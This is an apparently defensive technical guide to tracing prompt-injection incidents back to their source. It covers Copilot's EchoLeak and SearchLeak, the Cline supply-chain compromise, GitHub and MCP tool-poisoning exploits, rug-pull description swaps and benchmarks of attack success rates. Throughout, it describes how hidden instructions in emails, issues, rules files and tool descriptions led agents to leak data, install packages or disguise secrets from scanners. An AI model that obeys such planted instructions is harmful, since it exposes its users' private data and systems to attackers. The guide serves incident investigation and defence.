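An investigator needs the text of the conversation to find the attacker's address in Copilot's answer. Microsoft says the activity explorer in its data security product, Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI, can display prompts and responses. For agents that customers build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log contains only an identifier for the transcript, and that DSPM for AI "attempts to retrieve" the chat text, along with links to the resources the agent accessed. The wording suggests that the retrieval can fail.

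A Microsoft community post lists prompt content among the data in the company's audit logs. This conflicts with the more specific documentation, so an investigator should check an exported record before relying on the post.

An undated Microsoft training page recommends getting detailed interaction data through eDiscovery, a set of tools for finding and preserving records for legal purposes. The page says that audit records don't identify the employee's device, and that auditing doesn't cover Copilot in Teams when meeting transcripts are off. The page is partly out of date. It says the logs omit changes to Copilot's settings, but the current documentation says they include them, so the other limits may also have changed.

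A complete conversation includes the employee's question and Copilot's answer, but not the full context. These sources don't describe any way for a customer to get the exact passages Copilot passed to the model, so the investigator has to use the original email's identifier to retrieve it, if a copy still exists, and work out what the model received from it.

### Why the injection flag can stay unset

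Each accessed item in the current audit record can have an XPIADetected flag, which shows whether Copilot detected a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection, in that item. An investigator with a long list of emails might reasonably start with the flagged ones, but this would have missed the EchoLeak email.

Microsoft uses classifiers to detect injected instructions and stop them before they reach the model. Aim Labs' email succeeded because the classifiers classified it as harmless. A flag that records whether Copilot detected an attack stays unset when the detector misses an email, even if the attack works.

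The same problem would affect an investigation even if the classifiers were very accurate. If attackers send 100 malicious emails and the classifiers block 95, the other five reach the model without a flag. An investigator tracing a successful leak is looking for one of those five, because the flagged emails are attacks that Copilot detected and probably stopped.

A flagged item could still have caused harm if Copilot detected the attack but passed the text on anyway. The audit record has separate fields for whether Copilot's access to an item succeeded and whether a policy restricted it, which may help show whether this happened. A flagged email that arrived shortly before a similar unflagged one may have been the attacker's first attempt. The investigator can also run a newer detector on the unflagged emails, since it might recognise an attack that the original classifiers missed.

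Some records may not have the flag field at all. The schema in Microsoft's overview doesn't include it, and the sample records there are from December 2023. An investigator who finds no flags in an export has to check whether the field is unset or doesn't exist.

### SearchLeak: an instruction in a link

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a separate flaw in Copilot, CVE-2026-42824, with a similar name and result. The employee had to click a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft site. The link's web address included a search query containing the attacker's instructions, which Copilot treated as a prompt and followed. Varonis showed that Copilot could search the employee's mailbox and put an email's title in the address of an image, which her browser then requested through Microsoft's Bing.

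Microsoft has fixed the flaw on its own servers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Varonis presented a proof of concept and that no one had observed an actual attack.

The emails that Copilot accessed here were the data being stolen, and none of them needed to contain an instruction. An investigator who expected another EchoLeak could easily be misled. The conversation would show the instruction as the employee's own prompt, and she might be suspected because of something she never typed.

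XPIADetected wouldn't help because it applies to the items Copilot accessed. The audit record flags prompts separately with JailbreakDetected, which shows whether a prompt tried to get around the model's restrictions. A request to search one's own mailbox might not trigger that flag, though the rest of the prompt could.

The best evidence would be the link's full address in the employee's browser history or the company's web logs. If the text in the link matches the recorded prompt, and she opened the link just before Copilot received the prompt, the link very probably supplied the instruction. The investigator can then look for the message that delivered the link, which could have arrived by email, Teams, Slack or WhatsApp. Varonis recommends monitoring Copilot search links for queries that contain web page code or instructions to put data in image addresses.

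Copilot was supposed to turn any image code in its answer into harmless text, but it did this only after it had finished writing. By then, the browser had already requested the image. An investigator who saw only the final answer might think that the protection had worked and that no data had left the company.

### When the leak or the instruction is elsewhere

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser made the first outgoing request, so the browser or the company's network might have a record of it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack that leaves no such record. It targeted users who had connected Gmail to Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. A malicious email could make the agent send private data directly from OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the user's computer or the company's network. OpenAI fixed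 the flaw before Radware published its findings in September 2025.

The company would still have the email, though Radware says the instructions in it could be in hidden text. The company would probably need the conversation history or OpenAI's records to find out which emails the agent read and where it sent the data.

Sometimes the conversation in which data leaks doesn't include the original email, because the instruction came from the assistant's memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers several attacks on Copilot, including one that combined persistence with data theft, and discusses Copilot's memory feature. Microsoft has patched the flaws, tracked as CVE-2026-24299. The common fields Microsoft lists for its audit record don't include memory reads, so an investigator would have to examine the saved memories and then look for the earlier conversation that created the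 suspicious memory.

### Searching from leaked data to the email

Suppose a confidential pricing memo is found outside a company, and the investigator suspects that Copilot leaked it. The steps below start with the memo and narrow the search to an email.

1. **Find the conversations that included the memo.** The investigator exports the Copilot audit records for the relevant period and searches both the accessed resources and the Contexts field for the memo's identifier. Microsoft says that filtering by accessed resources has to happen offline, after exporting the results as a CSV file. If the organisation has connected its audit data to Microsoft Defender, the investigator can search it there too. An employee may also have pasted the memo's text into a prompt, which wouldn't appear as an accessed file.

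2. **Read the prompts and answers.** The thread identifier in the sample audit records links the messages in a conversation. The investigator looks for an answer with an image or link whose address contains information from the memo. This answer is the anomalous event, and its full address should reveal where the data went, even if the first part belongs to Microsoft. If the tools display a formatted answer, the investigator should ask for the underlying text, because the address may not be visible otherwise.

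3. **Check where the prompt came from.** If the employee's prompt contains the instruction to send the data, the investigator should ask her about it and look for a link with the same text before searching for a malicious email. This step separates a case like SearchLeak from one like EchoLeak.

4. **Search the mailbox for the destination.** The name of the attacker's server works better as a search term than the complete address, because the address in the answer also contains the stolen data and may encode some characters differently. The search should cover deleted and archived mail. It should also cover hidden text, which an ordinary mailbox search may or may not index.

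5. **List the other outside items in the conversation.** If the search finds nothing, or finds an item without an instruction, the investigator lists everything Copilot accessed from the start of the conversation up to the harmful answer. Emails from outside the company come first, along with documents that outsiders wrote or edited. An email that has little to do with the employee's question but was among the accessed items deserves particular attention. Neither an unset injection flag nor a missing reference in the answer is a reason to remove an item from the list.

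6. **Read the candidates in full.** The investigator preserves each original, recovers its text and looks for a request that reaches beyond the item's own contents. The email must have arrived before the answer that leaked the memo. If none of the items contains an instruction, the next places to look are Copilot's memory and the documents that the audit record may have missed.

7. **Test the best candidate where possible.** The investigator can put a copy of the email and a harmless substitute for the memo in an isolated test account, then ask the same question with and without the email. If Copilot leaks the substitute only when the email is present, this is strong evidence. If it leaks nothing, the email may still be the source, because Microsoft may have changed Copilot since the incident. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes some links and images from incoming outside content,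 so the model might not even receive the same text.

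## Repository content that misdirected coding agents

A coding agent's sources are often easier to recover than an office assistant's. Developers keep code in Git, which stores every committed version of a file, whereas a customer whose office assistant leaks data depends on whatever the provider chose to log. But coding agents also read a lot of text that Git doesn't store. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) lists what an agent may read when a developer asks it to fix an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page): the issue's text, its comments, linked PDFs, websites it mentions and the source code.

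### What history survives

Most of the published cases involve GitHub, a site that hosts Git repositories. An agent there may read files, issues, pull requests (proposed changes that other people review), and the output of automated jobs.

| What the agent reads | What survives a later change | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source files, readme files and rules files | Every committed version | Edits that nobody committed, and commits dropped when someone rewrote the branch |
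| Titles and descriptions of issues and pull requests | Earlier versions, in the edit history | Everything, if an administrator deletes the issue |
| Comments | Earlier versions, and a notice if someone deletes the comment | The text of a deleted comment |
| Dependencies, the outside packages a project uses | The exact version number, if the project has a lock file | The package itself, if the public library removes it |
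| Build and workflow logs | The output of each step, for 90 days by default | Anything a step didn't print |

People who can write to the repository can delete old versions from the edit history of an issue or comment, but copies elsewhere may preserve the text. GH Archive, which records public GitHub events, may still have the text of a deleted issue if the repository was public. GitHub also emails people about new issues and comments, so a copy of deleted text may remain in someone's inbox.

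### Which version the agent read

For files, the investigator needs the commit the agent had checked out, which is the version of the project in its working folder. If the agent ran in a GitHub workflow, an automated job triggered by an event in the repository, the run's record normally includes the commit. On a developer's own machine, the agent's log may contain only the branch name, but Git's local history, the reflog, records which commit the folder was on and when that changed.

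Git can then produce each file as it was in that commit. If the agent's transcript contains the file's text, the investigator should compare it with Git's version, because the developer may have had uncommitted edits.

The current branch can mislead in the same two ways as a live link. A maintainer may have removed the attacker's text since the agent read the file, or the text may have reached the branch only after the agent read it. The time of the push or merge is better evidence of the order than the commit date, because a developer can write a commit weeks before it reaches the branch and can set its date to anything.

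Issues and comments don't belong to a commit, so the investigator has to use the time of each fetch to work out which version the agent saw. One prompt can mix versions from different times. A workflow may copy an issue's title from the event that started it, and the agent may fetch the comments a few minutes later. If the attacker edits both in between, the agent gets the old title and the new comments. An agent that reads files through a tool server instead of a checked-out copy also gets the version that is current at the time of the call, unless it asks for a particular commit.

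### The Cline compromise

The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, is the only case in this section with a documented effect on users. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised person published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Installing it also installed the agent OpenClaw. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), says that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that the program itself was identical to the previous release. The package was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads and says Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

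The injection had probably happened 20 days earlier. In December 2025, Cline had added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan (2026), a security researcher, found this flaw, reported it to Cline on 1 January, and published it in *Clinejection* on 9 February after several unanswered messages.

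In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the release to issue 8904, whose title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package before continuing. An account with a name resembling one of GitHub's own opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The issue is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from GH Archive. The new title wouldn't have affected a run already under way, because the workflow took the title from the event that started the run.

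The package's address in the title led to a commit in the attacker's fork, a personal copy of Cline's repository. The address appeared to belong to Cline's own repository because GitHub lets people reach a fork's commits through the original project's address. An investigator who found the install command in a log could easily mistake the package for Cline's code, then fail to find the commit on any of Cline's branches.

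The triage workflow had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release. But it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse, with the nightly job that published test versions. Rizwan explains that code running in the triage job could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them with access to the publishing credentials. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. A clean-up step had failed without printing anything, which is a known sign of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and released.

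This chain fits together well, but the step from the issue to the stolen credential is an inference. None of the three accounts includes the log of the run that issue 8904 started. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have used the workflow but doesn't mention the issue. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method of token theft hasn't been publicly confirmed. Khan had tried similar titles on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the install command every time, so the issue's title could have worked. The workflow log from 28 January would be the best evidence of whether it did.

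It is also unclear what the attacker's code did once it ran. The package fetched another script from a page that the attacker later deleted. Bargury writes that he couldn't recover any of the attacker's deleted scripts, but he marks this one as recovered in his list of evidence.

The dates could have misled an investigator. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure on 9 February. The unauthorised release appeared then, on 17 February, but the malicious issue was opened 12 days before the disclosure, while Khan's test copy of the repository was public. Someone who searched only the issues opened after 9 February would have missed it. Cline had also removed the workflow by 17 February, so no run that day could explain the release.

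On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and found no unauthorised releases. There were no unauthorised releases at that point, but Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked. An audit of releases cannot show which credentials an attacker still has.

After the unauthorised release, Cline used its repository history to look for further damage. It matched every version of its editor extensions to a Git tag and a workflow run, and compared the npm packages published in the original exposure window file by file with the source code. It also checked that every commit on the main branch came from a team member or a reviewed pull request. It found no other unauthorised releases or commits.

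### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent connected to GitHub through a tool server. The agent opened a pull request in a public repository, revealing the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had created the repositories for the test.

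Tracing the agent's calls backward leads from the pull request to the private repositories, and then to a list of issues on the public repository. The user had asked the agent only to look at those issues. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes one of them, which contained a complaint that the project's author deserved more recognition and a request for the agent to read the readme files in all of the author's repositories and add a chapter. Searching for the private details in the pull request would have led only to the private repositories, because the issue didn't contain those details. The pull request matches what was requested in the issue.

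In a real case, GitHub would probably record the user as the author of the pull request, because the agent used the user's account. The agent's software asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to always allow them. So neither the author's name nor a recorded approval would be good evidence that the user meant to publish anything. Without the trace, an investigator would have to work out which issues were open when the agent looked, recover their text from that time, and read them all.

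### A hidden comment in a pull request

In another demonstration, Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, GitHub's Copilot Chat revealed private code and the description of an unpublished security flaw. The instruction was in a pull request's description, inside an HTML comment that the page didn't display. It affected any user who asked Copilot about that pull request, even one with no connection to the person who wrote the comment, and Copilot could read whatever that user could read.

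When the researcher posted the hidden comment, GitHub sent the repository's owner the usual email notification, but it omitted the hidden text. An investigator who relied on the email as a copy of the pull request would wrongly conclude that the pull request was harmless, so investigators need to read the raw text of the description.

Copilot's answer leaked the data through a series of images, each standing for one character. The browser requested them all through GitHub's own image service, which hid the attacker's server much as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak. The hidden comment listed the image address for each character. An investigator who recovered that comment and, from the browser, the full image addresses in the order they were requested could probably work out exactly what had leaked. With only the domain names, she might notice an unusual number of images but couldn't tell what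 they stood for.

By August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off images in Copilot Chat. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, partly because of its potential harm. Legit Security describes only its own tests, so the OECD entry shouldn't count as evidence of a theft.

### Agents that run in GitHub workflows

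Researchers demonstrated several more attacks of this kind in 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes one that uses comments and works on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the security company Novee found flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that a single untrusted issue could compromise an automated workflow. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how an issue in a public repository caused GitHub's own workflow agent to reveal data from private repositories in the same organisation. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, says nobody has confirmed a real attack using that flaw.

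Microsoft (2026) found injected instructions in public repositories that use AI agents from several vendors. In one case, an issue that looked like a feature request caused an agent to add a hidden script to a documentation page and open a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the script could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft doesn't report any harm to visitors. The repository was a fork of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked.

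Hidden text addressed to an AI is usually innocent. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese news summary, describes a study in which researchers at Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, found 2,281 pieces of hidden text for AI agents in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. Development teams had written 67% of them for their own agents, for example to divide up tasks. Only 43, or about 2%, were attacks on someone else's agent.

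The researchers also tested the 43 attacks on five models. Four models never followed them, and a small, fast one did in eight cases.

### Why rules files are hard to trace

A rules file gives a coding agent standing instructions, such as which coding style to use or how to run the tests. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and the editor Cursor has a folder for such files. The software loads these files in every session, so their text is in the context during thousands of harmless tasks as well as the harmful one, and comparing good and bad sessions won't identify it as the cause. The text can also enter the context before the user's request, in which case a trace that stops at that request, as AgentTracer's first search does, will miss it.

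Detectors that look for instructions aren't much help either, because a rules file consists of instructions. An instruction to load a script from a certain address might be an attack or an ordinary company rule. The reader may need to ask the team which it is.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, tested a rules file that seemed to contain only advice on writing web pages but also had instructions in invisible characters. When a user asked Cursor for a simple page, it produced one that loaded a script from an outside site and didn't mention the script in its reply. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot, but Karliner gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often either tool would follow such a file.

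If an agent's transcript records the files it writes, the attack does leave a trace there, although Karliner says it leaves none in the chat history or coding logs. The script was also in the page, so Git would preserve it once someone committed the page. An investigator could start from the commit that added the script, find the session that wrote it, and examine the rules files that session loaded.

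Git can also identify the commit that last changed each line of a rules file. If the harmful behaviour began soon after one of those changes, the investigator can repeat the request with the earlier version of the file. GitHub's review page didn't display the invisible characters in Karliner's tests, so a reviewer may have approved a pull request without seeing the instruction. GitHub added a warning about such characters in May 2025.

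Malicious rules often survive when someone forks a project. The fork's history normally includes the commit that added them, so the investigator can follow it back to the parent project. If a developer copied the file from a forum or a template, the file's history in the repository begins on the day of the copy, and the investigator has to find the original elsewhere.

Some rules files sit outside any repository. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, and nobody knew how it had arrived. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but included an instruction for Codex to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

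The researchers showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, so a website is a plausible source, but this doesn't establish what happened to this customer. An investigator could check the browser's download history and the source web address that macOS and Windows often store for downloaded files.

In the researchers' tests, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package. Codex first changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. A user might notice the problem weeks later in a project with no malicious file, so an investigator has to check when the settings changed and which session changed them.

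A similar file for Claude Code worked about half the time. It redirected Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled, which could then pose as Anthropic's model, so a transcript could contain replies that no Anthropic model had written. An investigator who reran the real model on the stored context would not reproduce those replies and might wrongly conclude that the context was harmless.

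### Where the agent's log ends

Khan's test on a copy of Cline's repository includes the record of Claude's tool call. The record contains the install command, a short description of its purpose, and a limit that would return only the first 50 lines of output to Claude. It doesn't contain the package's install script, which ran as soon as Claude gave the command.

To follow what the script did, the investigator needs records from outside the agent.

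| What the investigator needs to know | Where the evidence may be |
|---|---|
| Which programs did the command start? | Process records from the operating system or security software |
| Which servers did they contact? | The network's connection and domain-name logs |
| Which files or settings did they change? | File times, backups and Git |
| Did they affect other automated jobs? | Those jobs' logs, and the list of cache entries |
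| Has anyone used the stolen credentials? | The usage logs of the service that issued them |

The time of the tool call and the identity of the process that ran it link the two sets of records, much as in AgentSight. If several agents were running on the same machine, the time alone may not be enough to link them.

Workflow agents make this harder because GitHub's standard machines exist only for one job. Their process records and temporary files are lost when it ends, unless the operator sent them elsewhere. In the Cline case, the surviving evidence came from a different job's logs, the public archive of events and the published package.

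The agent's part of the record can also be incomplete. Microsoft says the GitHub action that runs Claude Code has a setting to include its full output in the workflow log. Turning it on helps investigators but can expose secrets, since anyone may be able to read a public repository's logs. In Microsoft's lab test, an injected instruction caused Claude to read an API key with its file-reading tool. The log showed the tool call, but Claude had altered the key before printing it, so GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets didn't recognise it and a search for the exact key would have failed too. Anthropic blocked this way of reading the key in May 2026.

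Claude Code's settings can also help explain why a later command ran without a prompt. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that when a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command in a local settings file. The saved entry doesn't prove that the command ran on a particular day. The file may also contain passwords, so investigators should restrict who can read their copy.

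An investigator may read the right commit and still find nothing suspicious. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0din team in which a repository that looked clean could expose Claude Code users to a reverse shell. A reverse shell is a connection that lets an attacker control the computer. If a harmful connection began just after the agent ran a project's setup commands, the investigator should find out what those commands fetched or started, even if every file seems harmless.

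Repository content sometimes triggered commands without involving the model. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven coding agents. A project folder can contain local Git settings that name a command, and Git runs it when the agent's software checks which files have changed. The command runs without an approval prompt and outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent. In Claude Code, it ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

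The model hadn't read any instruction in this case, so searching its context would be a waste of time. The incident still looks like prompt injection because a developer opened a stranger's project with an agent and something harmful happened. An investigator can tell the two apart by checking whether the harmful program started before the session's first model call. If it did, no text in that session's context could have caused it.

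The investigator also has to preserve the original project folder, including the hidden folder where Git keeps its settings. According to GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026), cloning a repository in the usual way doesn't copy those local settings. The malicious setting would therefore have reached the developer some other way, such as in a zip file or shared folder, and an investigator who downloads a fresh copy of the project from its website won't find it.

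## Tool descriptions that were poisoned or silently changed

An injected instruction may be in the description of one of a coding agent's tools, so an investigator can read every file, issue and web page the agent fetched and still miss it. Many tool descriptions come from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools.

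### What a tool server sends

The agent's software requests a list of tools from each connected server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists the parts of a tool definition. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Name | Identifies the tool in calls |
| Title (optional) | Gives users a readable name |
| Description | Explains in ordinary language what the tool does |
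| Input schema | Lists the parameters, each of which can have its own description |
| Output schema (optional) | Sets the format of the results |
| Annotations (optional) | Describe how the tool behaves |

Tool names, descriptions and input schemas enter the context before the user's request, as t1 does at entry 1 of the supplier incident. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of 11 agent frameworks, along with direct use of OpenAI's API. None had a deliberate defence against instructions in tool descriptions.

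Users usually see much less than the model does. The specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use and show a tool's inputs before calling it, but it doesn't require them to show the tool's description.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in April 2025 and named it tool poisoning. In the first test in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the editor Cursor had access to a tool that added two numbers but also had an unnecessary text parameter. The tool's description contained instructions to put the contents of a settings file and a private login key in that parameter, and to talk to the user about arithmetic instead. Cursor did so. It asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out the key.

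A full log would make this attack fairly easy to trace, because it would show the agent reading two sensitive files and then passing their contents to a calculator.

### When the log names the wrong tool

The attack in Invariant Labs' second test is harder to trace. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now contained a false technical reason for sending every email to one address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, the message went to the attacker.

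The agent didn't have to call the adding tool for this to work. An investigator would find a call to the trusted email tool with the wrong recipient, and might blame that tool's server. Searching all the tool definitions for the recipient's address would lead to the adding tool, but only if the operator had stored those definitions. Likewise, in the supplier incident, an investigator who cleared t1 would still have to check the descriptions of the agent's other tools.

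A tool's name can also mislead because different tools can share it. Under the specification, names should be unique within one server, but two servers can both offer a tool called "search". Software that combines their tools should add something to tell them apart, but the server's name may not be enough, since servers name themselves and two may use the same name. To identify a tool, an investigator needs the server's address or package as well as the tool's name.

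### How often poisoned descriptions work

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, a benchmark of attacks that cause harm through legitimate tools. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, then gave each model an ordinary request and a tool list with one poisoned tool added. An attack succeeded only if the model tried to carry out the malicious action with one of the legitimate tools.

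| Type of attack | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a parameter | The user asks to send an email, and another tool's description changes the recipient | 46.7% |
| Hijacking a request for the poisoned tool | The user asks for the time, and the clock tool's description makes the agent read a private key | 36.7% |
| Hijacking a request for a different tool | The user asks for a new file, and a "security check" tool's description makes the agent read a private key | 26.7% |

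Changing a parameter also leaves the least obvious trace, because the user did ask for an email. The investigator has to compare the email's recipient with the user's request.

Across 20 model configurations, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. The paper reports 1,348 test cases in total, but its counts for the three types add up to 1,497, so small differences between the types may not be meaningful.

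The team also moved instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides them in tool results, into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. Wang and colleagues think the moved instructions failed because they didn't specify when to act. An effective poisoned description usually has a condition, such as "before any file operation", and a plausible reason. Stock phrases telling the model to ignore earlier instructions raised the average success rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points, so searching for those phrases could miss many working attacks.

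MCPTox recorded what the models tried to do, without checking whether any harm followed. Shaikh and Montaruli actually ran the tools, testing 18 newer models on 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which placed the attack in tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. In most of these successes, the evidence was a call to the attacker's tool. A secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in only about 3% of all tests.

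The results depended mostly on the model. Amazon's Nova Pro followed the attacks 49.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, but these newer results suggest that this is no longer generally true.

The models' written output could also help an investigator. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description in its refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection but carried it out anyway. It's therefore worth looking for complaints about a description in the model's output from other sessions with the same tools, including sessions where nothing went wrong.

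Automatic scanning is less reliable. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a pattern-based scanner that rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

### A description that changes after approval

A server can show a harmless description until the user approves the tool, then replace it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. In a hypothetical variant of the supplier incident, e2 is harmless and the owner of the mail tool plants the instruction in t1.

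| Day | What happens | Start of t1's hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company approves the mail tool | 7c1e |
| 14 | The tool's owner adds the instruction | b90a |
| 15 | The agent emails the contract | b90a |
| 16 | The owner restores the original text | 7c1e |
| 20 | The investigator asks the server for its tools | 7c1e |

An investigator who compares t1's approved description with its current one will conclude that the description never changed. A hash of the description recorded during the session on day 15 would show that it had, but the investigator would need a stored copy from that session to read the instruction.

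*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a related flaw in Cursor, which the Check Point researchers call MCPoison. A project can include a configuration file that gives a name and a start command for each MCP server. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and then trusted anything under the same name. Someone who could edit the repository could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace it with a malicious one. In the researchers' test, the new command opened a reverse shell every time the victim opened the project.

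Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. Tenable, a security company, says nobody exploited the flaw before a fix existed.

In MCPoison, the attacker replaced a command rather than a tool description, so the evidence is in the configuration file and its Git history. But an attacker could also edit the file directly on the victim's machine, according to a Cursor advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). There may then be no commit to find. Asking for approval when the file changes doesn't protect against a rug pull by a remote server, which can change its tool descriptions while the file stays the same.

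### What the protocol requires when tools change

The specification allows a server's tool list to change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one when the list changes, but this is a recommendation that a malicious server can ignore. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server may send these notices only to clients (the programs that connect to it) that have requested them. A client that loses its connection to a local server has to request them again after reconnecting.

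The notice doesn't contain the old or new text, so the client has to fetch the list again. The rules for tools don't require the client to ask the user for new approval, compare hashes or keep the earlier definitions. A tool definition has no version number. Clients should log tool use for auditing, but a log of calls can omit the descriptions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reported in March that current clients didn't alert users when a definition changed.

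The agent may also be using an older tool list than the server now offers. In a Cursor forum thread titled *MCP*, users complained that Cursor didn't act on change notices during a session. Caching can have the same effect. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires each server to state how long a client can treat its list as fresh, but the server may change its tools sooner. A client can also keep using an expired list if it can't reach the server. Long lists arrive in parts that the client caches separately, so the agent may have a mixture of old and new definitions.

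An investigator who queries the server may also get a different list because the list can depend on the user's permissions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes recommends that clients identify themselves in every request. A malicious server could use this to recognise the investigator's program and send it a harmless description.

### Why a changed hash isn't proof

Legitimate developers change their tools often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

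In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifiers. Another figure, 4.2%, covers servers that moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Such a move could mean that the server was hijacked or that a company switched hosting providers. Kraishan didn't contact the servers to find out which.

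A study by Bharti, cited in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), found a lower rate of change, with only 8.6% of 19,099 servers rewriting their registry description during 88.6 days. That study covered a shorter period and a narrower kind of change, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Both concern a server's registry entry, which doesn't contain the descriptions of its individual tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that researchers still haven't measured how often live tools need rescanning.

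### Tracing an action to a tool description

The investigator first has to recover what the model received, then test whether it mattered.

1. **Recover the definitions in force.** The stored context of the model call before the harmful action is the best source. Telemetry may have a copy if the operator turned on the optional field for tool definitions, as may the client's cache or a company gateway that shares tool lists among users. The investigator needs the definitions of every available tool, including parameter descriptions and annotations.

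2. **Identify the package version.** Some servers are packages that run on the user's machine. A lock file or the installed files may show which version ran, and the investigator can start that version in an isolated environment and request its tool list. If the configuration didn't specify a version, the software may have installed the newest one that day. The registry can't supply old tool definitions because it never stores them, but source code often can. Kraishan extracted 69,027 tool declarations from 4,238 repositories. A remote server may leave nothing comparable, and it may also vanish quickly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

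3. **Compare hashes.** The investigator compares the definition in force with the one the user approved. Hashing each definition separately avoids false differences when a server merely lists its tools in another order. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which means recording the approved version or hash and checking it before the tool runs. If the hashes match, the description hasn't changed since approval, but it may have been malicious from the start.

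4. **Read the text and any changes to it.** The most suspicious passages concern something outside the tool's own job, such as other tools, private files or the recipients of emails. The investigator should also check for invisible characters.

5. **Rerun the task with each description neutralised.** This is an ablation of the tool definitions. The investigator keeps the tool's name and parameters and replaces its description with a plain account of what it does, or with the approved version if that was harmless.

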